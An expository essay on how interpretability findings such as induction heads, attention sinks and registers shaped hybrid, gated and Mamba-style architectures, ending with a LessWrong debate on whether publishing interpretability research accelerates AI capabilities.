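Current hybrids use a few attention layers for recall and linear layers, such as SSMs, which need less compute, for most of the rest. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the ratio of linear to attention layers and found that it hardly affected how well the models predicted text. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, models with only linear layers scored between 0.1 and 0.35, against about 0.42 for full attention. With three linear layers for every attention layer, most designs came close to the full-attention score or exceeded it. Alibaba's Qwen team used the same ratio in Qwen3-Next, an open model from 2025.

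Many linear models also use a smaller component, the "short convolution", which mixes each token with the few before it and became standard after Mamba popularized it. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 post by Mamba's developers, traces it partly to H3's shift SSM, and through that to Anthropic's work on induction heads. Researchers later intervened on activations in models trained for recall and found that Mamba does use this convolution to tie values to keys, as intended.

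The explanation of how hybrids work is still changing. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that recall in hybrids depends on the linear layers as well as the attention layers. The linear layers first encode which token is which, then build the query that attention uses to search. A developer who removed linear layers to save computing power could therefore break recall without changing the attention layers. This finding came years after people started building hybrids, but it could guide the next round of changes.

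### Attention with nothing to attend to

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, which is a problem when the head has nothing useful to copy. An induction head that reaches a word for the first time has no earlier match, but it must still distribute its full attention weight among the available tokens.

Trained transformers often put this spare attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it, and the model can learn to give it a value near zero, so that copying it does almost nothing. The sink works like a threshold that a match has to beat. If the sink scores 5 and three other tokens score 0, the sink gets 98% of the attention. If one of the other tokens is a match and scores 8, that token gets 95%.

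In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed how much models depend on sinks. They tried to run language models on endless text by keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory. Llama 2 13B broke down as soon as the first token dropped out, with a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the tokens' meaning hardly mattered. Xiao's team also trained small models with an extra token to serve as the sink, and these models needed only that token instead of four ordinary ones.

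OpenAI built a similar remedy into its open gpt-oss models in 2025. Each head learns a number b, which joins the sum at the bottom of softmax:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

With b = 5 and three attention scores of 0, the weights add up to 0.02, so the head doesn't need a sink token to attend to almost nothing. The discovery of attention sinks came before this design, since OpenAI's model card compares the design to them. But the card doesn't give results with and without b, so the benefit of b is unknown.

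Image models gave clearer evidence. Also in 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that about 2% of the patches in DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, had abnormally large activations. Most were patches of plain background. Probes showed that they held less information than other patches about their own position and more about the whole image, which suggested that the model was using them as scratch space. When the researchers added a few blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose and retrained the model, the abnormal patches disappeared. On one standard test of locating objects without labels, using the model's internal features, the success rate rose from 35% to 55%. Image classification accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%.

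This comes closest to the fair test of premise 5, because the team based the change on a diagnosis of the model's internals and checked that the defect was gone. However, the large gain was on a task that depends directly on clean internal features, and another model, OpenCLIP, scored slightly lower on that task after the change.

The Qwen team found its gated attention design, from 2025, by comparing about 30 variants, and inspected the models afterwards. A gate multiplies the output of each attention head by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so the gate can switch a head off. The variants had gates in different places and were tested in models with up to 15 billion parameters. The best position lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8. The inspection showed that the average share of attention on the first token had fallen from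 46.7% to 4.8%, which helps to explain the gain. Qwen3-Next uses the design in its attention layers.

### Canon layers and Mamba-3

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's Canon layers, from 2025, bring the idea behind the short convolution back to transformers. The argument for them starts with the first step of the induction mechanism. A transformer uses attention, which can search the whole text, merely to find out which token came just before. A Canon layer does this more cheaply by adding to each token a learned mixture of itself and the three tokens before it:

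h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

Allen-Zhu reported that this roughly doubled small models' reasoning depth on artificial tasks. Knowledge of how recall works partly motivated the change, but the evidence came from training many small models and comparing their scores, not from inspecting what they had learned.

This approach has led to the prediction that hybrids will need some attention until someone improves recall inside their linear layers. According to the follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), linear layers are good at using knowledge and at very short contexts, but recalling something from more than a few hundred tokens back needs attention. Linear layers learn such recall so slowly that even much longer training probably wouldn't let them replace attention over long texts. The paper outlines an experiment that would test the prediction.

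Mamba's own developers have since turned to control theory and the older literature on state space models (SSMs). *Mamba-3* (2026) takes its three main changes from these sources: a more general update rule for the state, complex numbers in that rule to help the model keep track of changing conditions, and several inputs and outputs for each SSM. The third change raised average accuracy on language tests by more than a percentage point in models with about a billion parameters.

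Mamba-3 also drops the short convolution. Adding it back made performance slightly worse and did not improve recall on realistic tasks, although small models had more difficulty learning artificial recall tasks without it. The developers think the new update rule and some added constants serve the same purpose, but they haven't studied the mechanism. If they are right, the convolution is replaceable, but the finding about recall that inspired it is still useful.

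### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton warned in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers keep building their own understanding into AI systems, which helps for a while before more general methods overtake these systems. In chess and Go, programs that relied on search and learning beat those built on human knowledge of the game.

Architecture seems to fit this pattern. Simon and colleagues write that people discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error. Chan has said the lesson applies to almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks. Apart from attention, the exceptions Chan listed were residual connections (which create the residual stream), layer normalization (which keeps activations at a steady scale), and better ways of encoding each token's position. None of these came from tracing circuits in trained language models.

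McGrath points out that intentional design doesn't involve writing a network's rules by hand. Goodfire wants to use additional computing power to decide what a network should learn through backpropagation, and expects this to increase the gains from scaling. That is a reasonable defence of guiding training, but it doesn't apply to a layer designed by hand to store the previous token.

A better defence of the recall designs is that Mamba's gate contains no human knowledge about what is worth remembering. It lets the model select what to remember, and training determines the selection. H3's shift SSM is more like the structure Sutton warned about, and later versions turned it into an ordinary learned convolution and then removed it. The findings that lasted were about what a network must be able to do, such as searching by content or attending to nothing.

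Most of these comparisons used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. Qwen3-Next uses a hybrid design and gated attention, which is evidence that some of the ideas still work at a larger scale, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes there.

### From one trained model to an architecture

Steven Byrnes distinguishes understanding a trained model from understanding why an architecture suits a task, which helps explain what interpretability added. Researchers found induction heads in trained transformers, but that finding didn't explain why SSMs were worse at language. Fu and colleagues still had to turn the mechanism into a test and run it on other architectures.

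Even without the induction-head work, researchers might have arrived at a test of associative recall. Arora and colleagues trace research on it back to 1969, and Fu and colleagues took one of their two tasks from a 2016 paper. The induction-head work gave researchers a reason to believe that this old task mattered for language, when they had many possible tests to choose from. That was a real contribution, but a smaller one than deriving a design from a circuit. Olah hoped for richer feedback from each experiment, and the study of registers is a better example of this because the internals of one model directly suggested the architectural change.

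### Whether publishing interpretability speeds up AI

Nearly all of these gains were in capability. The new designs predict text better, find information in long documents, or run faster. They give developers no new way to choose a model's aims or stop it from deceiving people, so they support the claim about better architectures but not the one about control. For people who study interpretability to make AI safer, this is a reason to worry.

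*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, used *Hungry Hungry Hippos* as a concrete example of the worry. It pointed out that Anthropic's work on induction heads had helped inspire the paper's architecture, H3, and that the creators of a later design, Hyena, had also thanked interpretability researchers. The post's author thought that neither paper would bring advanced AI much closer and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but took the two papers as proof that understanding models better can lead to more capable ones. The author also saw them as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. The post suggested that researchers could share it privately, perhaps borrowing methods from military research, but conceded that this would do great harm to scientific progress.

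Chan replied that people had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. Because such successes are rare, each one is weak evidence of how likely the next is, and a single real one could matter a great deal. Chan therefore thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

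Other replies disagreed about who gains more from a new finding. One commenter argued that capability research is easier and has far more people working on it, so it will gain more from any general insight. They wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on models' values, where a discovery would mostly help safety. Another replied that this conclusion doesn't follow, because if there are many easy ways to make models more capable, one more adds little, while a first workable way to make them safe could be extremely valuable. A third thought secrecy would damage a young field and it would be good if capability researchers switched to interpretability.

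Much of this had already come up in the 2019 discussion of Olah's views. Byrnes thought that knowledge of particular trained models was good for safety, while knowledge of why architectures work mostly helped capabilities. Olah expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it sped up AI, and said that signs of a speed-up would call for more caution. Another commenter described how things could go wrong even if the research succeeded. In that scenario, theorists explain the current models, and experimenters use the explanations to search more efficiently for better ones, which produces a new generation of stronger models that nobody understands yet.

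After reading the Mamba paper, Chan took the worry more seriously and called this line of research the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities. Chan also said that an earlier argument that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the leading models now seemed substantially weaker. But a commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *a rocket interpretability analogy*, wrote that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway, and warned against judging a technique by the paper that introduces it.

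The history of research on recall partly supports this doubt. Hybrids existed before researchers explained why they worked, and the recall task is decades older than the discovery of induction heads. Without that discovery, developers would probably have reached similar designs, though perhaps later and after more failed attempts.
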